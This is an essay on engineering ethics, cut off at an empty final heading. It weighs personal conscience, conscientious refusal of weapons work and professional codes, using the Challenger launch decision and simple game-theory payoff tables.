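Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, points out that all of Huck's reasons favor handing Jim over. Huck has only his sympathy to set against them, and he can't turn it into an argument. He never considers that nobody can own a person. Huck concludes that morality is more trouble than it's worth and decides to do whatever comes handiest.

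People often tell Huck's story to show that conscience is unreliable, and they are right. But his conscience isn't vague. He has no doubt that he ought to go ashore and tell somebody. That instruction is clear but wrong, which is a different and more dangerous fault than giving no guidance.

Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that a careful reading of the novel does not support the lessons philosophers, including Bennett, have drawn from it. The point about conscience does not depend on Twain, though, because Bennett also uses a historical case. Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps, told SS generals that they should be proud of having killed Jews in great numbers while remaining "decent fellows." He described the killing as a burden that duty required him to bear, and he suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions. Bennett concludes that Himmler did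 have a morality, and that it was wicked.

If Himmler was so wrong about good and evil that he had no conscience, he presumably couldn't have discovered this by examining his convictions. On that view, an engineer who examines her own convictions can't be certain that she has a conscience either.

Bennett's remedy is to test principles against sympathy. Wilfred Owen entered the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier, but after what he saw there he could no longer believe that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. Bennett doesn't think sympathy should always override principle. A mother may be right to hand a screaming child to the doctor, and he thinks the Allies were right to fight the Second World War despite its horrors. By this method, Daniel should think hard about the people the missile will hit, and Jane about the people it might have protected. Doing so could change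 either of their minds, but it won't necessarily lead them to agree.

### Three complaints that critics run together

Critics who say that personal values give engineers no guidance may mean that the concept of conscience implies no particular values, that people's values differ, or that even the values people agree on are too general to settle an engineering decision. Giubilini and Hegel give good reasons for accepting the first claim, but it does not prove the other two.

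The concept of conscience doesn't include any particular values, but an individual's conscience can. In the same way, the concept of a specification doesn't include any grade of steel or tolerance, though the specification on an engineer's desk may list both. An engineer who grew up among Quakers and shares their refusal of war knows that she should turn down work on a missile's guidance system, and probably on the launcher and the test range as well.

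The concept of conscience doesn't settle whether people's values differ, since everyone's conscience could contain the same values. There is decent evidence that they do differ. Giubilini cites work by the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Joshua Greene suggesting that people with different worldviews have different basic moral intuitions, and that reasons and evidence do little to change those intuitions.

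People who reach opposite verdicts may still share the same values. Thomas Aquinas thought of conscience as applying a general principle to a particular case, and he held that people often apply a sound principle wrongly. Two engineers might both believe that nobody should help to kill civilians. If one expects the army to fire the missile at cities and the other expects it to fire only at invading ships, they disagree about the facts, and better information might lead them to agree. It would not settle the disagreement between Jane and Daniel, because Jane would refuse to sink even the invading ships.

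Engineers who agree on both values and facts may still not know what to do. Suppose that everyone on a project wants to spare civilians. They can fit a cheap seeker that misses more often, or an accurate one that might make commanders more willing to fire near houses. Their shared value is relevant to the choice but does not settle it. Hegel makes this kind of complaint about the commandment against killing, and it does not depend on conscience being private. Rules that everyone accepts can be too general, and so can the clauses of a professional code. Jane's personal conviction is more precise here than the value her colleagues share, since it rules out both seekers.

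A critic has to look at the values that particular engineers hold and the decisions they face, and will probably find clear guidance in some cases and not in others. Jane has a clear answer about the missile but may have none about an altimeter that airliners and bombers both use.

### Integrity and guidance

Some philosophers who defend conscience think it is a mistake to expect it to supply moral conclusions. In their view, people work out what is right by reasoning, and conscience makes them feel that the conclusion applies to them. A person can know that theft is wrong and still take stationery home from the office without a second thought. Someone with a working conscience notices when their conduct doesn't match their beliefs.

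They add that people who repeatedly act against their deepest convictions not only feel guilt but can also lose their sense of who they are and what their life is for, and may become worse at judging for themselves. An engineer who always adapts to what her employer and profession expect ends up with no independent position from which to criticize either. Professions sometimes need such criticism. When American medicine accepted eugenics, a few doctors spoke out against forced sterilization.

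This is a good argument for taking conscience seriously, but it applies equally to Jane and Daniel. Forcing her to design the missile would damage her integrity, and forbidding him to help might damage his. The argument therefore gives an engineer no reason to imitate one rather than the other. Its supporters can accept this. They have often used the argument in debates about doctors who refuse to perform certain procedures, to win those doctors some protection. For that purpose, it helps that nobody has to decide whether the doctors' beliefs are true.

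In *Modern Moral Conscience*, O'Shea doubts that integrity can explain even why conscience is valuable. He describes a man who feels uneasy when his friends shout at women in the street but joins in because he wants them to accept him. The man is weak, but he would be worse if he joined in wholeheartedly. He would then have integrity, because his actions would match his convictions, but integrity is worth little if the convictions are bad enough.

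O'Shea wants to recover an older understanding of conscience. In the medieval church, conscience included a large body of shared teaching. Robert Bolt's play *A Man for All Seasons* presents Thomas More as a champion of private conviction, but the historical More warned against letting every man frame a conscience to suit himself. O'Shea holds that a genuine conscience requires a reasonable grasp of what matters morally. He compares this to consent to an operation, which requires the patient to understand the procedure in outline but not in every detail. People without that grasp may still have convictions that the law should protect, but following Kimberley Brownlee, he treats this protection as a separate question.

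On O'Shea's account, conscience would guide an engineer, because nobody without some moral competence would count as having one. But the engineer could not confirm by introspection that she has a conscience. Her competence depends on her education, the people she argues with and the traditions she learned from, and others can judge it as well as she can.

Other defenders of conscience reply more modestly that memory and eyesight are also fallible, and nobody stops using them for that reason. This is fair, but people correct a faulty memory by checking it against a photograph or another witness. Jane can likewise test her conscience against sympathy, argument and the experience of people unlike her. The more she relies on these checks, the less accurate it is to say that she is following her own values alone.

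An engineer with a settled conviction can tell by conscience alone which acts would betray it, and that is enough for Jane. This is no help to an engineer who has just joined the missile project and has not made up her mind, because she has no conviction to be true to yet. To form one, she will have to find out how the army means to use the missile and decide what she thinks about that.

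## Should engineers refuse projects they think morally wrong?

Jane knows that designing the missile would betray her convictions. That doesn't settle whether she should refuse to design it, or how her employer should treat her if she does. Conscientious refusal means declining a task because it would violate one's moral convictions. People make four different claims about it, and an argument for one may not support the others.

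| Claim | Applied to Jane |
|---|---|
| Duty to refuse | Jane would do wrong by designing the missile. |
| Permission to refuse | Jane would do no wrong by declining. |
| Right to refuse without punishment | The firm would wrong Jane if it dismissed or demoted her for declining. |
| Duty not to refuse | Jane would do wrong by declining. |

An engineer who has a duty to refuse a project is also permitted to refuse it, and an engineer who is permitted to refuse it has no duty to accept it. The right to refuse without punishment is less closely tied to that duty and permission, because it concerns what the firm may do. A restaurant may dismiss a cook who won't work late, even though he does nothing wrong by going home. Conversely, states have exempted conscientious objectors from fighting in wars those states thought just, so it makes sense to protect people even when one thinks they are mistaken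 to refuse.

### Florman's analogy with doctors and lawyers

Samuel Florman worked as an engineer in industry while writing and lecturing, and, as Florman (2007) recalled, he served on numerous commissions and panels on professional issues. In "Moral Blueprints", an essay in Harper's magazine in October 1978, he compared engineers with doctors and lawyers. Open Textbooks' *Moral Conflicts and Full and Honest Disclosure* (2015) quotes the central passage, which contains this argument:

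1. Every person is entitled to medical care and legal representation.
2. Access to expert engineering advice is equally important for every legitimate business, government agency and citizens' group.
3. Some of these clients would go without if engineers worked only for causes they believed in.
4. Therefore engineers, within the limits of conscience, will sometimes work for causes in which they do not believe.

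Florman's conclusion depends on an unstated premise about clients going without services. He adds that this tolerant view makes it easier for engineers to earn a living. That supports allowing them to take such work, but not requiring it.

Open Textbooks concludes from the passage that engineers have a duty to set aside conscience and carry out any task that society has sanctioned. Under the right conditions, this duty could apply to a pacifist asked to work on weapons. But the words it quotes from Florman support only a weaker claim, that engineers need not turn down every project they disagree with.

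To test the analogy, Open Textbooks describes a surgeon on call at a remote hospital whose patient is her worst enemy. Nobody else can operate, and almost everyone agrees that she must save him. But much of her duty comes from the lack of another surgeon, and she would do little harm by stepping aside if a colleague were available. Her reason for refusing would also differ from Jane's, because she hates the patient but sees nothing wrong with the operation, while Jane objects only to what her client wants. A closer comparison would be a surgeon whose patient asks for an operation she believes is immoral, and people disagree sharply about whether she may refuse.

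Lawyers are a better comparison, because they often represent people whose conduct they deplore. Even so, a profession can owe service to a client without every member owing it. A defendant's right to a lawyer does not entitle him to any lawyer he likes. American lawyers may turn down most clients, and the American Bar Association's model rules let them ask to be excused even from a court appointment if they find the client or cause so repugnant that they would probably represent the client badly. English barristers work under a stricter "cab-rank" rule, which generally requires them to take cases in their field whoever the client is. The engineering codes have no equivalent rule.

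A client's claim is also stronger the more it needs an engineer. A village with arsenic in its wells needs one about as much as a patient needs a doctor. Residents who want to know whether the dam above their houses is sound need one much as a defendant needs a lawyer, since the dam's owner has its own engineers. An arms company that wants a better seeker than its competitor's has only a commercial interest in Jane's services. The country that wants the missile for its defense may have a stronger claim, but Daniel is willing to do the work.

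Florman concedes a good deal with his proviso "within the limits of conscience". Not believing in a cause is different from believing it is wrong. An engineer may think a subsidized stadium is a waste of public money and still design its roof with a clear conscience. If the proviso covers any sincere conviction that the work is immoral, Florman allows Jane to refuse, and his argument applies only to milder disagreements. If it covers only work that almost everybody would find abhorrent, Jane is not exempt, but Florman then has to explain why a conscience should count only when most people agree with it.

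### What a refusal costs other people

Medical ethicists have argued about who suffers when a professional refuses. Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu think doctors have a duty not to refuse a procedure that a patient asks for if it is legal, safe, beneficial and consistent with good practice, and no right to refuse it without punishment. They argue that nobody is forced to become a doctor, and that people who object to part of a job can choose another career.

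In *Response from David S. Oderberg to "Against Conscientious Objection In Health Care"*, Oderberg asks whether a doctor conscripted into the profession would have more freedom of conscience than a volunteer. If the patient's need overrides the doctor's objection, it shouldn't matter whether the doctor chose the profession. He also imagines a lawyer who discovers that the way to become a partner is to build tax-avoidance schemes that follow the letter of the law but defeat its purpose. The lawyer did not agree to everything his profession rewards simply by choosing it.

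This answers the argument from free choice, but the argument from patients' needs is harder to answer. Oderberg says that a right to legal treatment is not a right to get it from any particular person, but that doesn't help a patient who can reach only one doctor. The British Medical Association's handbook, which Oderberg quotes, lets doctors opt out of some lawful procedures only if this would not endanger patients. Oderberg himself says doctors have no right to refuse a treatment when nobody could reasonably doubt that it is safe, beneficial and no threat to the doctor's integrity. He would mostly leave the courts to judge what is reasonable.

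When an engineer refuses, the firm usually loses one worker on one project, but sometimes the harm is greater. The only person who understands a flood barrier's control software could put a town at risk by walking out in storm season, and an engineer who resigns halfway through a design may leave colleagues to finish it without knowing what she knew. Such engineers may still be morally permitted to refuse, but they owe a proper handover first.

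Most engineers do less harm than doctors when they refuse work, which makes permission to refuse easier to defend. But they can also change jobs more easily, which weakens the case for a right to refuse without punishment. Oderberg contrasts a vegetarian waitress, who can find another restaurant, with a worker in Britain's state health service, who has far less choice of employer. Most engineers are closer to the waitress, but a torpedo designer in a town with one shipyard is closer to the health worker.

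Giubilini (2024), in *Professional obligations and the demandingness of acting against one's conscience*, suggests treating the medical dispute as a question of how much a profession can ask of its members. Health workers already accept higher risks than other people do, within limits, and he asks whether they should also accept having to act against their conscience. The question is usually easier to answer for engineers. A profession can ask more of its members when other people benefit more from it, and a firm that could give the work to Daniel would gain very little by making Jane do it, so it would also have little excuse for dismissing her if she refused.

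### Alpern's case for a duty to refuse

The philosopher Kenneth Alpern argued in the 1980s that engineers sometimes have more than permission. He thought that common morality already supplies the duty, without help from a code of ethics or a sensitive conscience:

1. Everyone should take due care not to contribute to serious harm to other people.
2. Due care includes finding out what harm one's actions may do, taking precautions against it, and being ready to make sacrifices so that it becomes less likely.
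3. The more harm people are in a position to contribute to, the more care they must take.
4. Engineers are often in a position to contribute to great harm.
5. Therefore engineers must be readier than most people to make sacrifices to prevent harm, which can include refusing work and risking their jobs.

The step from ordinary care to greater care is plausible. People expect a fuel tanker driver to be more careful than a cyclist, though the same moral rule applies to both. Since the argument is based on harm rather than personal convictions, it applies even to an engineer who has no misgivings.

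One objection to a duty to refuse is that it asks too much of people with families to support. Alpern replies that society can lighten the burden through effective regulation, legal remedies, and professional bodies willing to use censure, boycotts and strikes. On this view, if the public wants engineers to stop dangerous products at the drawing board, it should not leave them to bear the burden alone. This connects the duty to refuse with the right to refuse without punishment. *Public Versus Client Interests* (1975), an article in an ASCE journal, had already called for freedom to question clients' goals without fear of retaliation. That is a smaller freedom than the right to refuse, since an engineer can question a project and still work on it.

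Alpern's reply does not settle what an engineer must do when society offers her no protection. His principle requires greater sacrifices to prevent greater harms, so she probably must risk her job over car brakes that will fail, but not over a toaster that will wear out early.

Another objection is that managers, not engineers, decide what a company sells. Alpern answers that engineers also have control. Somebody had to draw up and submit the dangerous design, and the harm could not have happened if the engineers had refused. This is true of the engineers as a group, but if only one refuses, a colleague may submit the same design.

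The principle also fits a faulty product better than a weapon, because nobody wants brakes to fail but a missile is meant to do harm. If common morality permits force against an invader, the care it requires is care about who gets hurt, and Daniel can say that he is taking it. To establish a duty to refuse, Jane would need to show that all such harm is wrong, and Alpern's argument does not help her show this.

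### George and the keener chemist

In 1973 the British philosopher Bernard Williams invented a case in which refusing seems to make things worse. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to go out to work, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that does research into chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such warfare. The older man isn't keen on it either, but he points out that if George refuses, the laboratory will carry on and the job will go to a man with no scruples about the work, who will probably push the research along faster.

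The older chemist is using the replaceability argument, that refusing is pointless because someone else will do the work. This argument is usually used against a duty to refuse, since George does nobody any good by staying out if the harm will happen anyway. But if his replacement would be worse than he is, the argument implies that he has a duty not to refuse, because declining would let the research go faster.

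Williams aimed the case at utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best overall results. A utilitarian has to tell George to take the job. Williams objected that this ignores people's special responsibility for what they do themselves, as distinct from what others do because nobody stopped them. George's opposition to these weapons is also one of the commitments around which he has built his life, and the utilitarian asks him to drop it because of what a rival happens to want. Williams did not think that integrity always outweighs results. In a companion case, a traveler can save nineteen prisoners by shooting a twentieth, and Williams thought the traveler probably should.

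People who reject Williams's view of integrity can still doubt the older chemist's predictions. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the laboratory would leave the post empty for a year if George refused it. His refusal would then prevent, on average, a fifth of a year's work. If George takes the job, his keen young rival may go into civilian work, such as making paint, but he may instead join another weapons laboratory, in which case George has only changed where he works.

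The prediction that George will do less damage comes true only if he makes less progress than his rival would have. If he works honestly and well, much of the advantage of having him there disappears. If he goes slowly on purpose, he deceives the people who pay him, which common morality forbids, just as it forbids Jane to do her job badly in secret. An engineer who did this would also breach the faithful-agent duty. George could avoid the deception by telling the laboratory that he plans to slow the research, but it would then be unlikely to hire him.

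A hired killer can also say that somebody else would have taken the contract, and nobody accepts this as an excuse. The comparison assumes that George's work would be wrong, which is the point in dispute, but it does show that if the work is wrong, having a willing substitute does not make it right. At most, the substitute means that refusing won't help the victims.

Employers who use the replaceability argument cannot consistently use Florman's as well. If Jane's refusal is pointless because Daniel will do the work, it does not deprive the client of an engineer. The easier she is to replace, the less her refusal harms anyone, and the stronger her case for being allowed to refuse.

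### Just war theory for arms engineers

George's rival matters less if the work is wrong for anyone to do. Fichtelberg (2006) holds that arms engineers are subject to just war theory, the traditional principles on when states may go to war and how they may fight. One objection is that engineers are civilians who owe loyalty to an employer. Fichtelberg replies that weightier duties can override this loyalty, as when an employee rightly exposes wrongdoing, and that since the Nuremberg trials soldiers have not been able to excuse war crimes by saying they followed orders.

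Fichtelberg gives engineers only a weak duty concerning whether a war is just, because they do not start wars and the just war tradition does not blame ordinary soldiers for fighting in an unjust one. But he argues that engineers can choose their employers and should ask whether a company sells to aggressive governments or makes war more likely. He compares them to an engineer who designs machinery for a cigarette factory, knowing that tobacco harms people. He also cites Gustav Krupp, the German arms manufacturer whom prosecutors at Nuremberg indicted although he was a civilian. However, the court never ruled on Krupp's guilt because he was unfit to stand trial, and an industrialist who ran his own firm was in a very different position from an employed engineer.

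The duty to refuse is much stronger for weapons that nobody could use justly, because they are inherently cruel, indiscriminate or unchivalrous. Fichtelberg's hypothetical example of an unchivalrous weapon is camouflage that disguises soldiers as children or old people. He forbids work on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and their delivery systems, but allows research on defending against them. On this view George must refuse unless the laboratory's work is defensive, however keen his rival is.

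Most weapons fall between these and purely defensive ones. Fichtelberg calls napalm, flamethrowers and land mines "morally mixed" because they have a few legitimate uses and many illegitimate ones. He thinks a designer should ask whether the illegitimate uses will be common enough to make the designer responsible for them. But he sets no threshold, so engineers have to use their own judgment about most of the arms industry's products.

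Nuclear weapons are the most disputed item on Fichtelberg's forbidden list. He relies on a 1996 opinion of the International Court of Justice, which said their effects cannot be contained in space or time. But in the same opinion the court declined to decide whether a state could lawfully use them in an extreme case of self-defense, with its survival at stake. Supporters of deterrence will add that a country builds these weapons so that nobody will use them. Fichtelberg answers that engineers have no control over whether a government keeps to that plan. *Engineers, Ethics, and Nuclear Weapons* (1987) appealed instead to the ASCE code, urging civil engineers to oppose the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned US missile shield. It also discussed peaceful alternatives to nuclear-weapons work.

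None of this justifies Jane's pacifism, since just war theory assumes that some wars are just. If the missile can reliably hit an invading warship and avoid hitting a ferry, neither she nor Daniel has a duty to refuse under Fichtelberg's account of weapons. If the firm decided to fit it with a nuclear warhead, both would have that duty, even if Daniel's conscience didn't trouble him.

### Leaving or staying

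An engineer can refuse a project without leaving her employer, but one who avoids the arms industry altogether gives up most of her influence over it. An essay published by EMBS, the IEEE's society for engineering in medicine and biology, makes this case for working in the industry. Its author, a Vietnam veteran who came to oppose war, had declined to recommend defense jobs to bioengineering students in Maryland, but later decided that the industry needed more conscientious graduates, who could question remote killing by drone and press for limits on the weapons they helped design. The essay also calls for such engineers to be involved in developing biological warfare, which seems to conflict with Fichtelberg's ban unless this refers to defensive work. The essay gives no example of an engineer who changed a weapon this way.

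*My life as a NATO collaborator* (Borenstein, 1989) is an account by a pacifist who did have some effect. Nathaniel Borenstein, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, had marched against the Vietnam War at fifteen. In 1987 NATO invited him to a workshop on how people use the computers that control military forces. He meant to decline, and told the officer running his panel that some of its ideas were extremely dangerous. The officer replied that he should come, because NATO wanted to know about any dangers. Borenstein had felt free to refuse, but he began to think that refusing would be unethical, since he saw a risk that nobody else seemed to see.

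The risk came from "embedded training", in which operators practice on the same computer that controls the real weapons. Whether a launch command killed anybody would then depend, as he put it with slight exaggeration, on whether the word "SIMULATION" appeared at the top of the screen. An operator might misread it, or a programming error might leave it there after the exercise ended. Programmers also tend to write simulation software less carefully, because little depends on it, and a fault in it could spread to the rest of the machine. Something similar had already happened on November 9, 1979, when data from a war-game tape entered the US early-warning system by mistake and set off a six-minute nuclear alert.

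Borenstein's panel recommended avoiding embedded training in certain contexts and treating it everywhere as potentially very dangerous. He does not report whether NATO followed the advice. Open Textbooks says he was asked to develop the training simulation, but NATO asked only for his opinion, and he argued against the idea. His case therefore supports warning people about a danger in a weapons system, but it does not show that a pacifist should help build one.

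Borenstein was also visiting for only a week and had a university job to go back to, unlike the contractors at the workshop. He asked one of them whether the help system he was building was more likely than a conventional one to produce catastrophically wrong results. The man said it probably was, "if you were interested in that sort of question." Borenstein thought the contractors ignored such risks because nobody paid them to think about them. Even the academics on his panel, many of whom had projects in artificial intelligence, would not let the report reject the technology for these systems. They settled for saying that it was not "yet" ready and that funding should continue. The officers, whom he had expected to dislike, took his side. He came home less sure that pacifists should leave the military to people who like violence, and more worried about how military money affects researchers.

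In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern artificial intelligence methods, asked safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies. In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (Bengio, 2026), he granted that insiders have information and resources that the public lacks, but thought their work was not slowing a dangerous race enough. He also runs a nonprofit that wants to recruit them. The month before, Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, one of those companies, had responded to a colleague's resignation. In his reply, quoted in *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026), he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent and said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger stayed, so he and Bengio disagree about where a worried person can do more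 good.

People who stay for the good they can do have a motive to overestimate it, because staying also lets them keep their salaries and friends. An engineer can guard against this by deciding beforehand what would make her leave and telling somebody outside the firm. If George takes the job, he could resolve to resign if the laboratory moves from working on protective masks to working on the gas itself. He could also ask himself after a year what he has changed. If he has changed nothing, his only remaining reason for staying is that someone worse would take his place, and by then he may know whether that is true.

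## The objection that private conscience ignores the values of the profession

Michael Davis distrusts private conscience, however clear or correct it is, because he thinks an engineer who objects to a project on purely personal grounds objects alone, and her employer can replace her. He argues that engineers protect one another and the public by keeping common standards. His main example is an engineer's decision the night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded.

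### The night before the launch

On January 27, 1986, Robert Lund was vice president for engineering at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that built the space shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the boosters' segments. NASA planned to launch the next morning, when the temperature was forecast to be about 26 degrees Fahrenheit. Cold stiffens rubber, and Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared sealing a joint with a cold ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. On the coldest earlier launch, with the rings at 53 degrees, hot gas had leaked past the first of the two rings in a joint.

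That evening Lund told NASA on a conference call that his engineers advised against launching below 53 degrees. According to testimony in the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, one NASA official was appalled by this advice and another rejected the reasoning, but NASA would not launch without the company's approval. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson again argued for a delay. Boisjoly recalled that no engineer spoke in favor of launching.

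In an account published by the Online Ethics Center, Boisjoly adds that Jerry Mason, the senior manager, asked in a low voice whether he was the only one who wanted to fly. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and UPI (1986) listed him among the four company officials who overruled the engineers. An O-ring failed during the launch, and all seven astronauts died.

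Luegenbiehl and Davis ask what Mason wanted Lund to do. He might have meant that managers deal with people and engineers with things, so Lund should ignore his technical knowledge. They find this implausible, because Mason was an engineer himself and had just gone back over the evidence. They conclude that thinking like an engineer means giving safety a certain priority as well as using technical knowledge. They suppose that Lund gave up that priority when he began to weigh safety against the interests of his company and its client.

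Lund gave a different explanation. He told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, and that on this evening the roles switched without his noticing. He and his colleagues tried to prove that the motor would fail. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. If he was right, he lost track of the rule about which side has to prove its case, and nobody persuaded him that safety mattered less. His explanation still supports Davis's argument, because such a rule stays in force only if everybody in the meeting follows it, and one person's convictions can't ensure that.

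### Davis's argument from convention

Davis made his case with Luegenbiehl in their teaching module, and alone in a 1991 essay, *Thinking Like an Engineer*, which treats a code of ethics as central to advising engineers and judging their conduct. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A profession is a group of people who cooperate in order to serve an ideal better than they could separately. For engineers, the ideal is something like the efficient design, construction and maintenance of safe and useful objects.
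2. Now and then an employer or client will want something profitable that puts other people at risk.
3. If engineers have no shared rule about this, an engineer can object only as a private person. Her employer can then treat her qualms as a disability, much like a tendency to make errors, and replace her with an engineer who has none.
4. If engineers generally put public safety first, she can object as an engineer. She can reasonably hope that her employer will defer to professional judgment, and that other engineers will help her if it does not.
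5. Every engineer therefore has good reason to want the others to keep the rule, and anyone who benefits from their keeping it should in fairness keep it too.
6. Therefore engineers should not rely on private conscience alone when they decide how to practice.

On this account, a code of ethics is a convention, and engineers need to know it for the same reason a baseball player needs to know the rules before deciding what to do with the ball. Lund's engineers were entitled to expect his support. According to Luegenbiehl and Davis, he should have told Mason that a company wanting a vice president who thinks like a manager should not have hired an engineer.

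Luegenbiehl and Davis also imagine Mason replying that safety counts for a lot, but that his job and Lund's are at stake, and that NASA will look for a more agreeable supplier if Thiokol blocks the launch. They answer that Lund could defend an exception for himself only by citing his own interests or his company's. He could not let other engineers use the same excuse, because the code exists to stop those interests from deciding such cases. This argument resembles Kant's test. Hegel complained that the test takes some existing practice for granted, but Davis can accept this because engineers already have a practice they want to preserve, and Lund's exception would undermine it.

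Davis thinks engineers owe this duty even if they never promised to follow a code. Lund would still have had to behave as an engineer should if he had never joined a society with a code. According to Davis's entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the profession never accepts "I didn't promise" as a defense, because it considers claiming to be an engineer commitment enough. Luegenbiehl and Davis compare the obligation to a contract implied in law, which rests on what it is fair to require of somebody who has accepted a benefit.

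Davis also doesn't think engineers' duty to follow a code of ethics comes from society. No law binds all engineers to one, and the public probably knows too little about engineering to have a view on most of the ethical questions it raises. Laws and public opinion once supported slavery, so their support for a rule doesn't show that people ought to follow it. A duty based on promises or public demands would bind engineers whatever their code contained. Davis wants a reason that depends on the contents, so he asks whether a rational engineer would want others to follow rules like those in the code.

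The weakest step is probably the appeal to fairness. A man whose neighbors sweep the street in front of his house every morning benefits from their work, but he has not agreed to take a turn. Davis would say that an engineer is different because she uses the title and profits from the trust that goes with it. In *Ain't No One Here But Us Social Forces* (2010), he argues more generally that engineers take on most of their responsibility by their own voluntary acts. Using a title is voluntary, but it is less clear that an engineer who has never read a code accepts its details by doing so. Still, she can hardly be unaware that people expect engineers to care about safety.

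### Two engineers and an unsafe design

The following example, which is not Davis's own, illustrates why good intentions might not be enough. Ruth and Omar work for a firm that wants them to sign off on an unsafe design. If both refuse, the firm can't easily replace them and has to fix the design. If only one signs, the design goes ahead, the signer gets a promotion and the other loses their job. If both sign, the design goes ahead, neither gains an advantage, and both have to live with the danger. The numbers below show how good each result is for Ruth and then for Omar.

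| | Omar refuses | Omar signs |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth refuses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Ruth signs** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Omar refuses, Ruth gets 4 by signing and 3 by refusing. If he signs, she gets 1 by signing and 0 by refusing. Signing is better for her whatever he does, and the same is true for him. If each follows their own interest, both sign and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had refused.

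Now suppose that signing an unsafe design lowers an engineer's payoff by 2, perhaps because colleagues despise anyone who does it. If the other engineer refuses, signing now gives 2 and refusing gives 3. If the other signs, signing gives −1 and refusing gives 0. Refusing is better in both cases, so both refuse and get 3. Any reduction greater than 1 would have the same effect.

Davis also expects engineers to support a colleague who objects, but support alone has a different effect. Suppose that other engineers find work for anybody who loses a job by refusing, so that refusing alone is worth 2 instead of 0, and that signing carries no penalty. If Omar signs, Ruth now does better to refuse. But if Ruth refuses, Omar still gets 4 by signing and only 3 by refusing. One of them will probably sign, and the unsafe design will go ahead. Supporting objectors protects them, but protecting the public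 also requires some pressure on the people who would take their place.

A defender of the personal-values approach can point out that guilt is also a reason not to sign. If Ruth and Omar would both feel guilty enough, neither will sign, and they need no code. This is correct, and it shows that Davis's argument depends on engineers having consciences of uneven strength. Ruth may be sure of her own conscience and know nothing about Omar's. If his is weak, she still refuses, but she loses her job and the design goes ahead anyway. A shared rule gives her some idea of what he will do.

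The argument depends on both engineers preferring the result in which both refuse. Jane and Daniel disagree about the missile, so they have no such shared preference. Suppose Jane gets 4 if nobody builds it, 2 if Daniel works on it without her, and 0 if they both work on it. Daniel gets 4 if they both work on it, 3 if he works without her, and 0 if nobody builds it. Without a rule, she refuses and he accepts, so she gets 2 and he gets 3. A rule against weapons work would raise her to 4 and reduce him to 0, while a rule requiring engineers to accept it would reduce her to 0 and raise him to 4. A rule made both Ruth and Omar better off, but any rule about the missile itself makes either Jane or Daniel worse off, so Daniel has no reason of the kind Davis describes to join Jane in a ban.

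The objection that private conscience ignores the profession's values is strong against an engineer like Lund, whose colleagues agreed about what he should do. If engineers share no rule about weapons, the objection is weak against Jane, because she has no such rule to ignore. An employer who thinks she has a professional duty to accept the work needs a separate argument, such as Florman's about clients' access to engineers.

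Davis's argument suggests that Jane is in a weak position, because she can object only as a private person. But comparing her qualms to a tendency to make errors is unfair to her. An engineer who makes errors is unpredictably unreliable on every project, whereas Jane's objection is predictable and does not affect her work on a bridge. The comparison also does not settle whether she has a right to refuse without punishment, and so whether the firm may replace her for objecting.

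### A rule that nobody enforces

Something has to impose the cost of 2 in the example. Luegenbiehl and Davis concede that engineering societies generally don't enforce their codes. A member who violates one is unlikely to receive even a formal censure, and most American engineers have no license to lose. Apart from her own conscience, she mainly has to fear the bad opinion of people who know what she did. Lund might have faced more, since Luegenbiehl and Davis suggest that the government could bar such an engineer from projects it funds and that his employer could come to see him as an embarrassment. But these penalties usually follow a disaster, and most unsafe decisions don't lead to one.

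Enforcement matters less if engineers follow the rules anyway, and Luegenbiehl and Davis acknowledge that their argument assumes engineers do. If engineers did not generally act as the code requires, the code would be "a dead letter", like the rules of a game that nobody plays, and Lund would have to rely on private judgment. As evidence that engineers do follow the code, Luegenbiehl and Davis point out that Lund's engineers recommended against the launch, as people who put safety first would do.

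That evidence is weaker than it looks, because common morality also forbids sending seven people up in a rocket that is likely to explode, and an engineer who had never heard of a code might have given the same advice. Boisjoly's testimony is another reason for doubt. Although he opposed the launch as hard as anybody in the room, he told the Commission that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer's advice and then make its own decision, and that he therefore saw no point in doing more than he had done. If even he thought managers were entitled to overrule engineers on a matter of life and death, the practice at Thiokol may have been for engineers to give safety priority in their advice and then defer, which is a much weaker convention than the one Davis describes.

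Davis and his colleagues also studied ten firms in and around Chicago that employed engineers. Byrne's (2000) review of Davis's book *Thinking Like an Engineer* reports that they found the engineers were not conscious of codes but did stress safety and quality. Davis can take this as good news, since engineers may follow a code without being conscious of it, just as most people who speak a language correctly can't recite its grammar. But the finding also makes the written code look less important, and it leaves open where the engineers' concern for safety came from. They may have learned it from older engineers or at home.

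The philosopher Edmund Byrne thinks Davis's argument has a basic flaw. Davis makes a code essential to a profession, then puts as much effort into showing how little codes achieve. The two claims are consistent if the practice is essential and the document only records it. But Davis sometimes relies on the document itself. As Byrne notes, Davis denied that software engineers were really engineers, partly because their code differed too much from engineers' codes. By that test, the programmer who writes the missile's guidance software would belong to a different profession from Jane, who designs its hardware, even if they sat in the same office and worried about the same things.

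Byrne also quotes Davis's wish for a systematic way to protect engineers who act ethically when an employer wants something else. He observes that some readers might take this as a suggestion that engineers unionize, but Davis never goes that far. A union or similar organization could provide what is missing in the example by finding jobs for members who refuse and penalizing members who replace them. With only a code, both depend on the goodwill of individual engineers.

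### Conventions that serve only their members

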